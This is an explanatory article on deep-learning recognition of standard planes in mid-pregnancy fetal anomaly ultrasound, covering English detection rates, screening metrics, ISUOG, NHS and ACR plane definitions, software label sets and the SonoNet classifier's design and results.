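# Deep learning for standard plane recognition in fetal anomaly ultrasound, and how it fails

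## The anomaly scan and the part of it that software takes over

The anomaly scan is a routine mid-pregnancy ultrasound, done at about 18 to 24 weeks, that looks for structural abnormalities in the fetus. The sonographer has to find a set of prescribed two-dimensional views, called standard planes, and judge the anatomy in each one. Deep learning systems, which are neural networks trained here on large numbers of labelled images, can now pick out many of these planes in the live video, save them and take the associated measurements. Some also flag images that may show an abnormality.

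The International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynaecology (ISUOG, 2022) recommends offering every pregnant woman a scan that checks the heartbeat, the number of fetuses, their size and basic anatomy, the placenta and the amniotic fluid. England's National Health Service (NHS) runs a narrower screening programme within that examination. According to its handbook chapter, *20-week screening scan*, the programme looks for 11 physical conditions, including some that benefit from treatment, some that need specialist care from birth and some from which the baby may die soon after birth. In the parliamentary answer *Pregnancy: Screening*, the health minister Sharon Hodgson (2026) put coverage at 98% for 2024/25.

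### How the scan works

An ultrasound probe contains a row of small crystals that turn electrical pulses into sound far above human hearing, usually between 2 and 9 megahertz for this scan. Each pulse travels into the body, and part of it bounces back wherever it crosses a boundary between tissues. The machine calculates the depth of each boundary from the time its echo takes to return. Sound moves through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so an echo that returns after 130 microseconds has come from about 10 centimetres deep. Stronger echoes make brighter dots on the screen, so bone appears white and fluid black. The machine sends pulses along a hundred or more neighbouring lines to build one flat slice of the body, which is one frame of the video, and repeats this tens of times a second. Higher frequencies give finer detail but do not reach as deep, which is one reason a thick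 abdominal wall makes the picture worse. Bone also casts a shadow, so a limb can hide what is behind it.

Much of the skill lies in choosing the slice. For abdominal circumference, for example, ISUOG specifies a cross-section as near circular as possible, with the stomach in view, the umbilical vein at a particular depth in the liver, and no kidneys. The sonographer can lose this plane by tilting the probe slightly, and the fetus may roll over during the search.

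The appointment usually takes around 30 minutes, according to the British government's leaflet for parents, *Screening in pregnancy*. The woman lies on a couch. The sonographer spreads gel on her abdomen to keep the probe in good contact with the skin, then slides, turns and tilts the probe while watching the screen. When a standard plane appears, the sonographer freezes the video, saves the frame and, if the plane is used for measurement, places electronic calipers or an ellipse on it. The main measurements, known together as biometry, are head circumference, abdominal circumference and femur length. Sonographers in England must archive images of six sections of the fetus. They must also examine a series of heart views, but the screening programme does not require them to save images of these.

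If the fetus lies awkwardly or the image stays poor, the hospital offers one repeat scan, to be completed by 23 weeks. If that also fails, the sonographer records the screening as incomplete. The second attempt is worthwhile because some of these cases eventually turn out to involve an abnormality (0.5–5% in studies cited by ISUOG).

If something looks wrong, the sonographer tells the woman the same day and may ask a colleague for a second opinion. The hospital refers her to specialists, who repeat the scan in more detail and may add an ultrasound study of the fetal heart or an invasive test for chromosomal conditions. Until the specialists have examined her, the finding means only a raised chance that something is wrong. The *Fetal anomaly screening standards valid for data collected from 1 April 2026* require at least 85% of referred women to be seen within three working days, or within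 five if the specialists belong to another hospital organisation. In 2020/21, the latest year for which Hodgson gave figures, the shares were 76.8% for the three-day target and 85.2% for the five-day target.

### How many anomalies the scan finds

According to NCARDRS, the national register of congenital anomalies, 68.0% of babies with a congenital anomaly in England received the diagnosis before birth in 2019. That figure covers every kind of anomaly, including many that no scan could show, and it includes diagnoses made by tests other than the anomaly scan.

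Aldridge, Pandya and colleagues (2022), in *Detection rates of a national fetal anomaly screening programme*, measured how often the scan itself detected anomalies. They audited 12,694 diagnoses of the 14 conditions that the programme then screened for, in pregnancies due between April 2017 and March 2020. Registration officers linked hospital, laboratory, surgical and post-mortem records, so the count included conditions that the scan missed but doctors found later. The audit excluded 5,811 cases found before the scan was due, as well as cases in which the pregnancy had ended or the woman had booked late or declined the scan. Of the remaining 6,009, the scan found 4,958, or 82.5%. It missed 915 and was inconclusive after two attempts in 80. In the other 56, the woman never had a complete scan because of gaps in the service.

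| Condition | Found at the scan | Rate at the scan | Rate by 23 weeks, earlier findings included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral renal agenesis (no kidneys) | 153 of 155 | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Anencephaly (most of the brain and skull absent) | 26 of 27 | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| Spina bifida (incompletely closed spine) | 692 of 738 | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Lethal skeletal dysplasia (fatal disorder of bone growth) | 177 of 190 | 93.2% | 95.2% |
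| Hypoplastic left heart (left side underdeveloped) | 421 of 454 | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Cleft lip | 1,300 of 1,453 | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Gastroschisis (bowel outside the abdomen) | 62 of 70 | 88.6% | 98.6% |
| Transposition (the two great arteries swapped) | 499 of 588 | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| Patau syndrome (extra chromosome 13) | 65 of 79 | 82.3% | 97.5% |
| Tetralogy of Fallot (four linked heart defects) | 535 of 710 | 75.4% | 78.4% |
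| Edwards syndrome (extra chromosome 18) | 155 of 210 | 73.8% | 96.5% |
| Atrioventricular septal defect (hole at the centre of the heart) | 513 of 741 | 69.2% | 79.4% |
| Diaphragmatic hernia (abdominal organs in the chest) | 303 of 498 | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| Exomphalos (organs in a sac at the umbilical cord) | 57 of 96 | 59.4% | 96.7% |

The four heart defects account for 525 of the 1,051 cases that the scan missed, about half. The cohort's detection rates for these defects and for diaphragmatic hernia are all above the "acceptable" threshold in the current English standards and below the "achievable" one. For transposition, these thresholds are 70% and 99%.

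Exomphalos comes last for a different reason. Earlier scans had found 88% of the cases, and those left were probably the hardest to see. *Impact of first-trimester ultrasound on early detection of major fetal anomalies* (Karim, Broughan and colleagues, 2025) measured early detection in 1,030,224 pregnancies. Of the 5,895 fetuses with a major anomaly found before birth, 32.7% had one diagnosed or suspected before 16 weeks. The share was 27.7% in hospital trusts with no protocol for checking anatomy at the first scan and 40.4% in trusts with the most detailed protocol, though the comparison could not adjust for staff skill. Even under the most detailed protocol, only 7.3% of transposition cases were picked up that early. As first-trimester scanning spreads, the cases left for the mid-pregnancy scan, and for any software used on it, will be harder to detect on average.

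The share of congenital heart disease (CHD), meaning any structural defect of the heart or great vessels present before birth, that is detected prenatally depends heavily on which cases are counted. The newest national cohort, *Congenital heart disease in England* (2026), covers 11,265 cases with birth or due dates from 2018 to 2020. Doctors detected 63.7% of them before birth, and 94.2% of those with hypoplastic left heart. Among infants who needed a heart procedure in their first year, the rate was 52% in 2020/21, according to HQIP's *National Congenital Heart Disease Audit* (2022). The campaign group Molly's Missing Views (2025), in *Update 52; NICOR Annual CHD Report 2025*, quotes the audit's 2025 report as also giving 52% and describing the rate as having reached a plateau. Part of the gap between the cohort and the audit comes from terminations. The cohort includes 1,766 of them, most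 presumably after a prenatal diagnosis, while the audit covers only babies who lived to need a procedure. Without those pregnancies, the cohort's rate would be roughly 57%. In the United States, fewer than half of cases are detected before birth, according to Kern-Goldberger, Combs and colleagues (2026), in *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Special Statement*.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

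These figures all measure sensitivity, the share of affected fetuses that the scan flags. Clinicians also call it the detection rate. Aldridge and colleagues use only the second term because they count an incomplete scan as a failure and measure a working service, not the test under neutral conditions. A scan that flagged every fetus would have perfect sensitivity but be useless, so two more measures matter. Specificity is the share of unaffected fetuses that the scan does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged fetuses that are affected. The counts below, for 10,000 scans, are invented.

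| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity here is 80% (80 of 100) and specificity is 98% (9,702 of 9,900). The positive predictive value is about 29% (80 of 278), so about seven in ten of the women called back have an unaffected fetus. They still go through the referral and further scans, and may be offered a genetic test.

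Predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With *p* for the share of fetuses affected:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Transposition affects about 4.1 in 10,000 births in the data of Karim and colleagues. In 10,000 scans, a test for it with the same 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would produce about three true alarms and 200 false ones, a predictive value of 1.6%. On a collection of images in which half the fetuses are affected, the same test would have a predictive value of 97.6%, only because the disease is far more common there than in a screening clinic. Many anomaly-detection studies rely on such collections because affected fetuses are so rare.

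The national audit of the English scan does not report specificity or predictive value. The register collects data only where someone suspects an anomaly, and the audit used only confirmed diagnoses, so it excludes false alarms by design. Anyone who wants to show that software improves on current practice therefore has a good national baseline for missed anomalies but none for false alarms.

### Why a scan misses an anomaly

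A sonographer can miss a defect by never obtaining the plane that would show it, or because the image of that plane is blurred, in shadow or cut at the wrong angle. The sonographer can also obtain a good image that shows the defect and overlook it.

In a Dutch audit, *Why are congenital heart defects being missed*, van Nisselrooij and colleagues (2019) reviewed the stored images of missed cases. In 49% the images were too poor to show the defect clearly, which the researchers attributed to the sonographer's difficulty in adapting the scan to the individual fetus. In 31% the images showed an abnormality that nobody had recognised, usually a hole between chambers or a fault in the aortic arch. In the remaining 20% the sonographer had obtained the planes properly and the anatomy in them looked normal. The views of the two vessels leaving the heart also scored lower for image quality in missed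 cases (1.9) than in detected ones (3.3).

Plane recognition helps most directly when the sonographer has not obtained a plane. Software that keeps a running list can show that a heart view is missing before the woman gets off the couch. It cannot move the probe, so the sonographer still needs the skill that was lacking in many of the Dutch cases. When a plane is poor, recognition helps only if a further model grades the image. A classifier that accepts a bad frame could do harm by ticking off a view that the sonographer would otherwise have tried again. Recognition does not help when a person overlooks a visible abnormality; that takes a model trained to tell abnormal anatomy from normal. If a good plane shows normal anatomy in a fetus with a heart defect, no reading of that plane would reveal the defect. The Dutch breakdown combines absent and poor planes in a single figure for inadequate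 images, so the share of misses that recognition alone could prevent is unknown, but it is at most 49%.

English hospitals would struggle to repeat the exercise because they are not required to keep the heart views. When a baby is born with an undetected defect, there may be no image to show whether the sonographer failed to obtain the view or misread it. Molly's Missing Views regretted that the national audit raised the retention of these views in 2023 but not in 2025. Software that automatically saves each plane would create such a record even if it were poor at finding disease.

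### The chain of automated tasks

Developers have split the sonographer's work into tasks that follow one another:

1. Recognise the plane. A plane classifier assigns each frame to one of the standard planes or to background, which means a frame that shows none of them, as most frames do. The sonographer still steers the probe and decides when the examination is complete.
2. Save it. The software picks a frame from the video, so that the sonographer need not press the freeze button. The sonographer accepts the choice or replaces it, and the maternity service answers for the archive.
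3. Grade it. A model checks whether the required structures are visible and the angle is right. Whether to try again, or to bring the woman back, remains the sonographer's decision.
4. Measure it. The software places the calipers or the ellipse. The sonographer confirms or corrects them, and answers for the number in the report.
5. Flag an anomaly. A model marks the image as suspicious. The sonographer decides whether to act on the mark, the hospital has the duty to refer, and a specialist makes the diagnosis.

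An error at one step carries into the next. If the classifier accepts a slice of the abdomen that is slightly too low, the ellipse may fit its outline perfectly and still give the wrong circumference. Sonographers in England refer a woman when the fetal head, abdomen or femur measures below the 5th centile, or when a fluid space in the brain reaches 10 millimetres, so a modest error can cause an unnecessary referral or prevent a needed one. The sonographer can catch the error only by rechecking the plane, which the software was meant to make unnecessary.

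Each link relies on a model trained on a collection of labelled images, called the training set. The developers hold back a separate collection, the test set, to measure how well the model performs on images that were not used in training. Neighbouring frames of one video are almost identical, so all the frames from one woman have to go into the same set; otherwise the test partly measures how well the model has memorised its training images.

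Studies of plane classifiers apply screening terms such as sensitivity to individual frames. A sensitivity of 95% for a heart view means that the classifier recognised 95% of the frames showing that view. It does not measure the share of heart defects found, which cannot be measured on a test set of only healthy fetuses.

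## Setting the target planes from the clinical guidelines

A plane classifier needs a list of views to recognise and a rule for deciding whether a frame shows one of them. Developers take both from guidelines that clinicians wrote for sonographers. The fullest international set comes from ISUOG, which published guidelines on the brain in 2020, the whole anomaly scan in 2022 and the heart in 2023. ISUOG grades most of its recommendations on planes as "good practice points", meaning they rest on the clinical experience of the experts who wrote them. Observational studies give firmer support to the extended set of heart views. A classifier trained on these definitions relies on the experts' judgement, even where their wording is loose.

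### Brain and face

The three brain planes are neighbouring cross-sections of the head. The transventricular plane runs through the lateral ventricles, two large fluid-filled chambers. In this plane the sonographer must find the cavum septi pellucidi, a small fluid-filled space on the midline, and the atrium, the rear part of the ventricle. The atrium contains the choroid plexus, a tuft of tissue that appears bright on ultrasound. An atrium at least 10 millimetres wide is suspicious, because enlarged ventricles often accompany abnormal brain development. A missing cavum can point to an absent corpus callosum, the bridge between the hemispheres, or to holoprosencephaly, in which the forebrain has not divided properly.

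Tilting the probe slightly towards the back of the head gives the transcerebellar plane. It should show the thalami (paired masses deep in the brain), the butterfly-shaped cerebellum and the cisterna magna, the fluid space behind it. This plane can reveal a malformed cerebellum and, indirectly, a spinal defect. According to ISUOG's brain guideline, up to 97% of fetuses with open spina bifida have a banana-shaped cerebellum. Tilting the probe even slightly too far may make a normal cerebellum look defective.

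The transthalamic plane lies parallel to the transventricular plane, slightly lower, and shows the thalami and the cavum. Sonographers use it mainly to measure the head, which can reveal microcephaly, an abnormally small head.

In all of these views, the skull bone nearest the probe casts a shadow over the hemisphere beneath it, so the image usually shows only the far hemisphere clearly. This limits both the sonographer and any software that analyzes the same image. ISUOG accepts this limitation because most severe lesions affect both hemispheres or shift the midline.

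For the face, ISUOG requires a view of the upper lip, cut parallel to the face, which can reveal a cleft. The sonographer must also check that both eye sockets are present and about one socket's width apart, which can reveal a missing or misplaced eye. The profile, a slice down the middle of the face, is optional and can show a small lower jaw or an absent nasal bone.

### Heart

The heart views follow one another as the sonographer slides the probe from the fetus's abdomen towards its head. ISUOG's heart guideline describes five levels:

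1. **Upper abdomen.** The stomach lies on the fetus's left, with the aorta to the left of the spine and the main vein from the lower body to the right. This view can reveal organs on the wrong side.
2. **Four-chamber view.** The two atria are about equal in size, as are the two ventricles. The wall between the ventricles is intact, and two separate valves open into them. The heart fills no more than a third of the chest and points about 45 degrees to the left. Hypoplastic left heart and atrioventricular septal defect can show here.
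3. **Left outflow view.** The aorta leaves the left ventricle, and its front wall continues the wall between the ventricles. A gap at that junction is a septal defect that the four-chamber view does not show.
4. **Right outflow and three-vessel views.** The pulmonary artery leaves the right ventricle, crosses the aorta and forks. Almost at the same level, the pulmonary artery, the aorta and the superior vena cava (the main vein from the upper body) appear in a row, each smaller than the last. Transposition and tetralogy of Fallot usually disturb this pattern.
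5. **Three-vessel-and-trachea view.** The arch of the aorta and the ductal arch, a fetal channel from the pulmonary artery, meet in a V to the left of the windpipe. This view can reveal coarctation, a narrowing of the aorta, or an arch on the wrong side.

The views above the four-chamber level matter because transposition and coarctation can leave the four chambers looking normal. They can also usually be obtained. ISUOG cites a survey of more than 18,000 fetuses in which 93% of examinations with an adequate four-chamber view also gave a satisfactory view of both outflow tracts.

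The heart guideline is hard to apply in software that processes one frame at a time, partly because ISUOG now regards the right outflow, three-vessel and arch views as a continuum in which a slight change of angle turns one into the next. Any boundary between their labels is therefore a convention, and two competent experts may label the same frame differently.

The guideline ends with a checklist of 19 yes-or-no items, and at least four of them depend on movement, so they cannot be checked on a still frame. The sonographer has to confirm that the heart has a regular rhythm of 120 to 160 beats a minute, and that the aortic valve, the pulmonary valve and the valves between the chambers open and close freely.

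A single frame also cannot show which side of the fetus is left. The sonographer first works this out from the way the fetus lies in the uterus. A normal fetus and one with reversed organs can produce matching frames if they lie in opposite directions, so correctly classifying a frame as the upper abdomen does not confirm that the stomach is on the left.

A frame can be correctly labelled "four-chamber view" and still be poor for judging the wall between the ventricles, depending on the angle of the ultrasound beam. When the beam runs parallel to the wall, the echo from part of the wall can drop out and leave what looks like a hole. Real holes of 1 or 2 millimetres are hard to confirm even in good conditions, though most have little clinical importance and some close before birth.

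### Abdomen, spine and limbs

The plane for abdominal circumference is the same slice that starts the heart examination. Besides size, it can reveal a stomach that is missing from view, or a "double bubble", the sign of a blockage just beyond the stomach. ISUOG adds three more abdominal views:

- The point where the umbilical cord enters the abdomen, with the bowel contained inside, can reveal gastroschisis or exomphalos.
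- The view of both kidneys can reveal that they are absent. A renal pelvis (the kidney's urine-collecting space) of 7 millimetres or more calls for another look in the third trimester.
- The bladder should be visible and should not reach the level of the cord. An enlarged bladder, or one that the sonographer repeatedly fails to find, is a reason for referral.

Some abdominal findings depend on the machine's settings. Bowel as bright as bone is a reason to refer, but ISUOG tells sonographers to turn down the brightness first and check whether the bowel is still brighter than the nearby bone. A saved frame records only one setting, so it can't show how the bowel looks both before and after this adjustment.

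ISUOG asks for lengthwise and cross-sectional views of the spine. The lengthwise view should show the vertebrae as two or three parallel lines under an unbroken line of skin. It can reveal spina bifida or a missing sacrum, at the base of the spine. How well the spine can be examined depends heavily on the fetus's position, and ISUOG does not expect a routine scan to examine it in every plane. If the spine views miss open spina bifida, the sonographer may still detect it from the appearance of the cerebellum.

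In the femur plane, both ends of the bony shaft must be visible, typically with the beam at 45 to 90 degrees to the bone. A short femur can be a sign of skeletal dysplasia. The sonographer also checks that both arms and hands, and both legs and feet, are present with their joints in a normal position, but need not count fingers or toes. This can reveal an absent limb or a fixed, abnormal joint. The limb check has no single slice with fixed landmarks, so "hand" and "foot" are less precise labels than "femur".

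### Two planes worked as checklists

ISUOG defines the two main measurement planes closely enough to turn them into tests. A frame passes only if it meets every requirement.

| Plane | Requirement | Likely reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal circumference | Outline as near circular as possible | Probe at a slant to the body |
| | Umbilical vein at the portal sinus, where it joins the veins of the liver | Slice too high, too low or slanted |
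| | Stomach visible | Wrong level, or an empty or misplaced stomach |
| | No kidneys in view | Slice too low or slanted |
| Head measurement | Cross-section at the level of the thalami | Slice too high or too low |
| | Hemispheres symmetrical | Probe tilted to one side |
| | Midline interrupted only at the front, by the cavum | Wrong level, or an absent cavum |
| | No cerebellum in view | Probe tilted too far back |

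The requirement of a circular outline has a geometric reason. If the abdomen were a cylinder of diameter *D*, a probe slanted by an angle θ would cut an ellipse with diameters *D* and *D*/cos θ. ISUOG allows sonographers to calculate the circumference from two diameters at right angles:

abdominal circumference = 1.57 × (front-to-back diameter + side-to-side diameter)

The factor 1.57 is π/2. For the two diameters of the ellipse, the formula gives the true circumference multiplied by (1 + 1/cos θ)/2, where θ is the slant. A slant of 20 degrees adds about 3%, or 5 mm on a circumference of 150 mm, and a slant of 30 degrees adds nearly 8%. At 20 degrees, the outline is only 6% longer in one direction than the other, which many people would accept as round. ISUOG sets no numerical limit for "as circular as possible", so a developer who automates the test has to choose one.

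Requirements that a structure be absent create a different problem. A model confirms that no kidney is in view by failing to find one, but it will also fail to find one in a blurred frame, so a bad image could meet that requirement by default. Conversely, a fetus with no cavum cannot pass the head checklist however well the sonographer scans.

### How the national protocols differ

The English programme starts from a list of 11 conditions, given in NHS England's *NHS Fetal Anomaly Screening Programme (FASP)* overview. The national audit lists 14 because it counts the four heart defects separately. Sonographers also report other significant findings, but the programme sets no detection standard for them because it lacks the data.

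The six images that hospitals must archive, according to *20-week screening scan*, show:

- the head circumference, with the atrium of the ventricle
- the cerebellum, with its width measured
- the lips and the tip of the nose
- the abdominal circumference
- the femur length
- the spine, including the sacrum

The sonographer must also assess the position of the organs, the four-chamber view, the left outflow view, either the right outflow or the three-vessel view, and the three-vessel-and-trachea view. The programme does not require hospitals to archive any of these. Its definition of the four-chamber view requires one complete rib to be visible, which shows that the slice runs straight across the chest. ISUOG's checklist does not include this requirement.

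These rules are current. The latest revision of NHS England's *Fetal anomaly screening programme handbook* (2015), dated 2 September 2026, changed the guidance on IVF pregnancies. The chapter on the 20-week scan is dated 15 May 2025, and the change log lists no changes to it since then. NHS England's *Fetal anomaly screening supporting information* (2026), which accompanies the standards in force since April, keeps the same number of conditions and scan dates.

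The American College of Radiology (ACR) revised its practice parameter in 2023 with four other professional societies. Like ISUOG's guideline, the parameter lists structures to examine, but the two differ on which items are required and which are optional.

| | ISUOG | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | About 18 to 24 weeks | 18 weeks to 20 weeks 6 days | From about 18 weeks |
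| Facial profile | Optional | Not among the archived images | Yes, with nasal bone |
| Both eye sockets | Yes | Not among the archived images | Not on the minimum list |
| Three-vessel view | Yes | Yes, or the right outflow view | If technically feasible |
| Three-vessel-and-trachea view | Yes | Yes | If technically feasible |
| Number of vessels in the cord | Optional | Two vessels count as a normal variant | Yes |
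| Keeping heart images | Stills and clips recommended | No requirement | Images of all appropriate areas |

The English scan window closes just as the heart views become easier to complete. ISUOG notes that scans at 20 to 22 weeks are less likely to need a repeat for these views than scans at 18 to 20 weeks. However, many women would rather know about a major defect as early as possible.

The protocols also disagree over the head measurement. ISUOG's 2022 guideline and the ACR both measure at the level of the thalami. England uses the transventricular plane, so that one image covers both the head circumference and the atrium, and ISUOG's brain guideline allows either plane. The ACR describes measuring the width of the head from the outer edge of the near side of the skull to the inner edge of the far side, whereas ISUOG prefers outer edge to outer edge. The results differ by a few millimetres.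 Software that places calipers by one convention but uses a chart built on the other will make an error of similar size and in the same direction every time.

The "20 + 2 planes" method is a teaching scheme for putting ISUOG's guidelines into practice. *How to apply the 20 + 2-planes method* (Chudleigh and Cohen‑Overbeek, 2025) presents it for trainees and newly qualified sonographers, who often know which view to obtain but not when to call it abnormal. Each of the 20 planes comes with structures to check and criteria for referral. The "+ 2" stands for two overviews, which Chudleigh teaches alongside the planes in *The 20 Planes Approach to the Routine Mid Trimester Scan*.

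Chudleigh and Cohen‑Overbeek list 65 abnormalities that the method should identify or exclude. ISUOG's *Mid Trimester Scan*, a training lecture on the same approach, gives 50. Both numbers reflect the teachers' opinions of what a correct examination should exclude, not measured detection rates. The committee based its measurement cut-offs on published data where it could and otherwise set them by consensus. The scheme is useful for software mainly because it attaches a decision to each plane.

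### The 11 to 14 week scan

Many of these definitions do not apply to the first-trimester scan. The cavum becomes visible only between 17 and 20 weeks, so every normal 12-week fetus would fail the head checklist. Before 19 or 20 weeks, the middle part of the cerebellum has not finished covering the fluid space beneath it, so a normal brain can seem to have a defect there. But the skull bones are still thin at this stage, so the sonographer can see the brain from almost any angle.

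At this stage, ISUOG's minimum for the heart is to see it beating regularly inside the chest. A more detailed early examination checks the position of the organs, the four-chamber view and the three-vessel-and-trachea view. The structures are so small that this examination relies on colour Doppler, which overlays blood flow on the image. ISUOG advises against basing early screening on the outflow views, which produce both missed defects and false alarms at that age. The ACR's late first-trimester list includes the skull, profile, stomach, cord insertion and limbs, with the four-chamber view only if feasible. Sonographers may also measure the nuchal translucency, a layer of fluid behind the neck, in a profile view with its own strict rules. A classifier for this scan needs its own labels and training images.

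### From guideline planes to software labels

No guideline body issues a list of labels for software, and developers have divided the same anatomy into different numbers of classes. One common coarse set has six: brain, abdomen, thorax, femur, the mother's cervix and "other". A common set of 13 planes separates most of the views an English sonographer obtains. Sets of 20 or more vary in their contents, so the last column below shows how a set modelled on ISUOG's guidelines would treat each view.

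| Guideline view | Six classes | 13 planes | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transventricular | Brain | Own label | Own label |
| Transcerebellar | Brain | Own label | Own label |
| Transthalamic | Brain | No separate label | Own label |
| Upper lip | Other | Own label | Own label |
| Profile | Other | Own label | Own label |
| Eye sockets | Other | None | Own label |
| Four-chamber | Thorax | Own label | Own label |
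| Left outflow | Thorax or other | Own label | Own label |
| Right outflow | Thorax or other | Own label | Own label |
| Three-vessel | Thorax or other | Own label | Own label |
| Three-vessel-and-trachea | Thorax or other | No separate label | Own label |
| Abdominal circumference | Abdomen | Own label | Own label |
| Position of the organs | Abdomen | Abdominal label, side unknown | Abdominal label, side unknown |
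| Cord insertion | Abdomen or other | None | Own label |
| Kidneys | Abdomen or other | Own label | Own label |
| Bladder | Abdomen or other | None | Own label |
| Spine, lengthwise | Other | Two labels (sagittal and coronal) | Own label |
| Spine, cross-section | Other | None | Own label |
| Femur | Femur | Own label | Own label |
| Arms, hands, legs and feet | Other | None | Labels without a fixed slice |

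With six classes, software can confirm that the sonographer imaged the head or the chest, but not that the examination was complete. Ten frames of the four chambers and none of the great vessels would get the same "thorax" label as a full set of heart views, so a checklist based on these classes could be complete even if transposition had been missed. The "brain" label covers both the head measurement plane and the transcerebellar plane, so it cannot be used to check that the cerebellum is out of view when the head is measured, as the rule requires. Images of the lips and the spine are labelled "other", which leaves no record that anyone looked for a cleft lip or examined the spine directly.

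A 13-plane set fixes most of this. A classifier using its labels still cannot confirm the three-vessel-and-trachea view, which both ISUOG and the English programme expect and which is particularly useful for finding coarctation. The set also has no label for the cord insertion, where gastroschisis and exomphalos can be seen. Its single label for the upper head views suits the English protocol, but a hospital that measures the head at the thalami would need to split it.

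Twenty or more labels can cover the whole list of views, but ticking them all off shows only that each view appeared on the screen. It does not show the heart's rhythm, how its valves moved, which side the stomach was on or whether the anatomy was normal.

Finer labels are harder for a model to learn because each has fewer training images and the classes look more alike. Telling a head from a femur is much easier than telling a right outflow view from a three-vessel view, so a model with 95% accuracy on six classes may be less capable than one with 85% on 20. To compare results across label sets, researchers must first merge the finer labels into the coarser ones. Splitting coarse labels into finer ones requires experts to go back to the images, so the choice of coarse labels at the start of a project is hard to undo.

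### Audit when the heart views are not stored

ISUOG recommends archiving still frames and video clips of the heart views so that others can later check that the examination was adequate. It also encourages departments to score stored images against fixed criteria and to review their CHD detection rates every year. An English hospital that keeps only the six required images can audit its views of the lips and spine this way, but not its views of the heart.

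Some hospitals may keep heart images anyway, but a voluntary archive is likely to mislead. Sonographers have more reason to save a clear or worrying view than a mediocre view of an apparently normal heart, and an auditor would expect to find missed defects among the mediocre views. Developers who train a classifier on English archives will probably find plenty of femur images but far fewer outflow views, and may have to record new scans to fill the gap.

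Software that saves planes automatically fills this gap only if it keeps images as well as labels. If the classifier mislabels a frame from the level below, a log that records only "three-vessel-and-trachea view, 10.42 am" preserves the mistake. A reviewer who also has the frame can correct the label and judge the anatomy. For the heart, a short clip is better because it preserves the movement included in the checklist. At a normal fetal heart rate, two seconds of video contain four or five beats.

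## Recognising the planes in live ultrasound video

Nearly all plane classifiers are neural networks adapted from ones that classify ordinary photographs. Baumgartner, Kamnitsas and colleagues (*SonoNet*, 2016) built the first one to recognise a broad set of planes in unrestricted video of whole anomaly scans. It is old for this field but still worth studying because they tested it on something close to a real examination.

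### From a frame to a label

A frame reaches the software as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. SonoNet turns this grid into a label in six steps:

1. The software crops the frame to 224 by 288 pixels, which removes the manufacturer's logo and the on-screen controls, and rescales the brightness.
2. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, three pixels by three, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. One grid might give a high total on a bright edge and another on a dark spot. Each grid produces a map of where its pattern occurs.
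3. Further convolutional layers repeat this on the maps from the layer before. At four points the network also shrinks the maps, keeping only the highest value in each block of four. The patterns can therefore build up from edges to curves to something like a vertebra. SonoNet has 13 of these layers.
4. Two last layers combine everything into one coarse map per class, 14 cells by 18. There are 14 classes: 13 planes and background. Each cell holds the evidence for that class in one part of the frame.
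5. The network averages each map to get a single score for the class.
6. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The class with the largest share becomes the label.

With *a*ₖ for the score of class *k* and *c*ₖ for its share, softmax is:

*c*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

The sum runs over all the classes. Suppose there were only three, and a frame scored 4 for the four-chamber view, 3 for the left outflow view and 1 for background. The shares would be 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, and the label would be "four-chamber view". The shares add up to 100% even for a frame that fits none of the classes, so a high share alone is not enough reason to trust a label.

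### Training and scoring

The weights come from training. The software runs a small batch of labelled frames through the network, measures how wrong the shares are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σₖ *y*ₖ ln *c*ₖ

Here *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the loss is −ln of the share that the correct class received. In the example above, the loss is 0.35 if the frame is a four-chamber view and 1.35 if it is a left outflow view. A confident mistake gives a much larger loss, such as 4.6 when the correct class receives a share of 1%.

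Background frames outnumber standard plane frames so heavily that a network could achieve a low average loss by classifying every frame as background. Baumgartner and colleagues prevented this by filling half of each batch with background frames and the other half with two frames of each plane. They also painted over the captions and calipers on saved images, because the network could otherwise have learned to recognise the caption instead of the anatomy.

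The training frames were randomly rotated, enlarged and mirrored so that the network could cope with fetuses in different positions. Mirroring loses little information, because a single frame cannot show which side of the fetus is left.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to score a classifier on video. If 96% of frames are background, software that recognises no planes at all is 96% accurate. Researchers therefore count, for each plane, the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), and calculate:

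- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall and precision are the frame-level counterparts of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and F1 combines them into a score that is closer to the lower of the two. The smallest network in the SonoNet experiments had an average recall of 0.864, slightly better than the version the researchers preferred, but its average precision was 0.354 and its average F1 was 0.461. It found most of the planes, but on average nearly two-thirds of the frames it labelled as a given plane were false detections.

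### SonoNet's results

The data came from 2,694 examinations by 45 sonographers, all on the same model of machine. The sonographers had saved 27,731 stills of the 13 planes, with the fewest of the profile (543) and the most of the transventricular view (4,868). As background examples, the researchers used 50 random frames from each training video and 200 from each test video, plus stills of views outside the 13, such as the hands, bladder and placenta. All the frames from any one examination went into the same set, either training or test.

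They then ran three tests. The first simulated live detection, with about 24 background frames for each frame showing a plane. In the second, they ran the network on 110 complete videos, averaging 13.5 minutes, and kept the frame with the highest score for each plane. Two clinicians judged whether these frames were correct. The third tested whether the network could draw a box around the right structure.

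| Plane | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct frame retrieved | Correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcerebellar | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 96.4% | 94% |
| Transventricular | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 100% | 96% |
| Abdomen | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 89.0% | 94% |
| Femur | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 96.7% | 76% |
| Lips | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 92.6% | 78% |
| Spine, coronal | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 95.7% | 82% |
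| Left outflow | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 78.5% | 70% |
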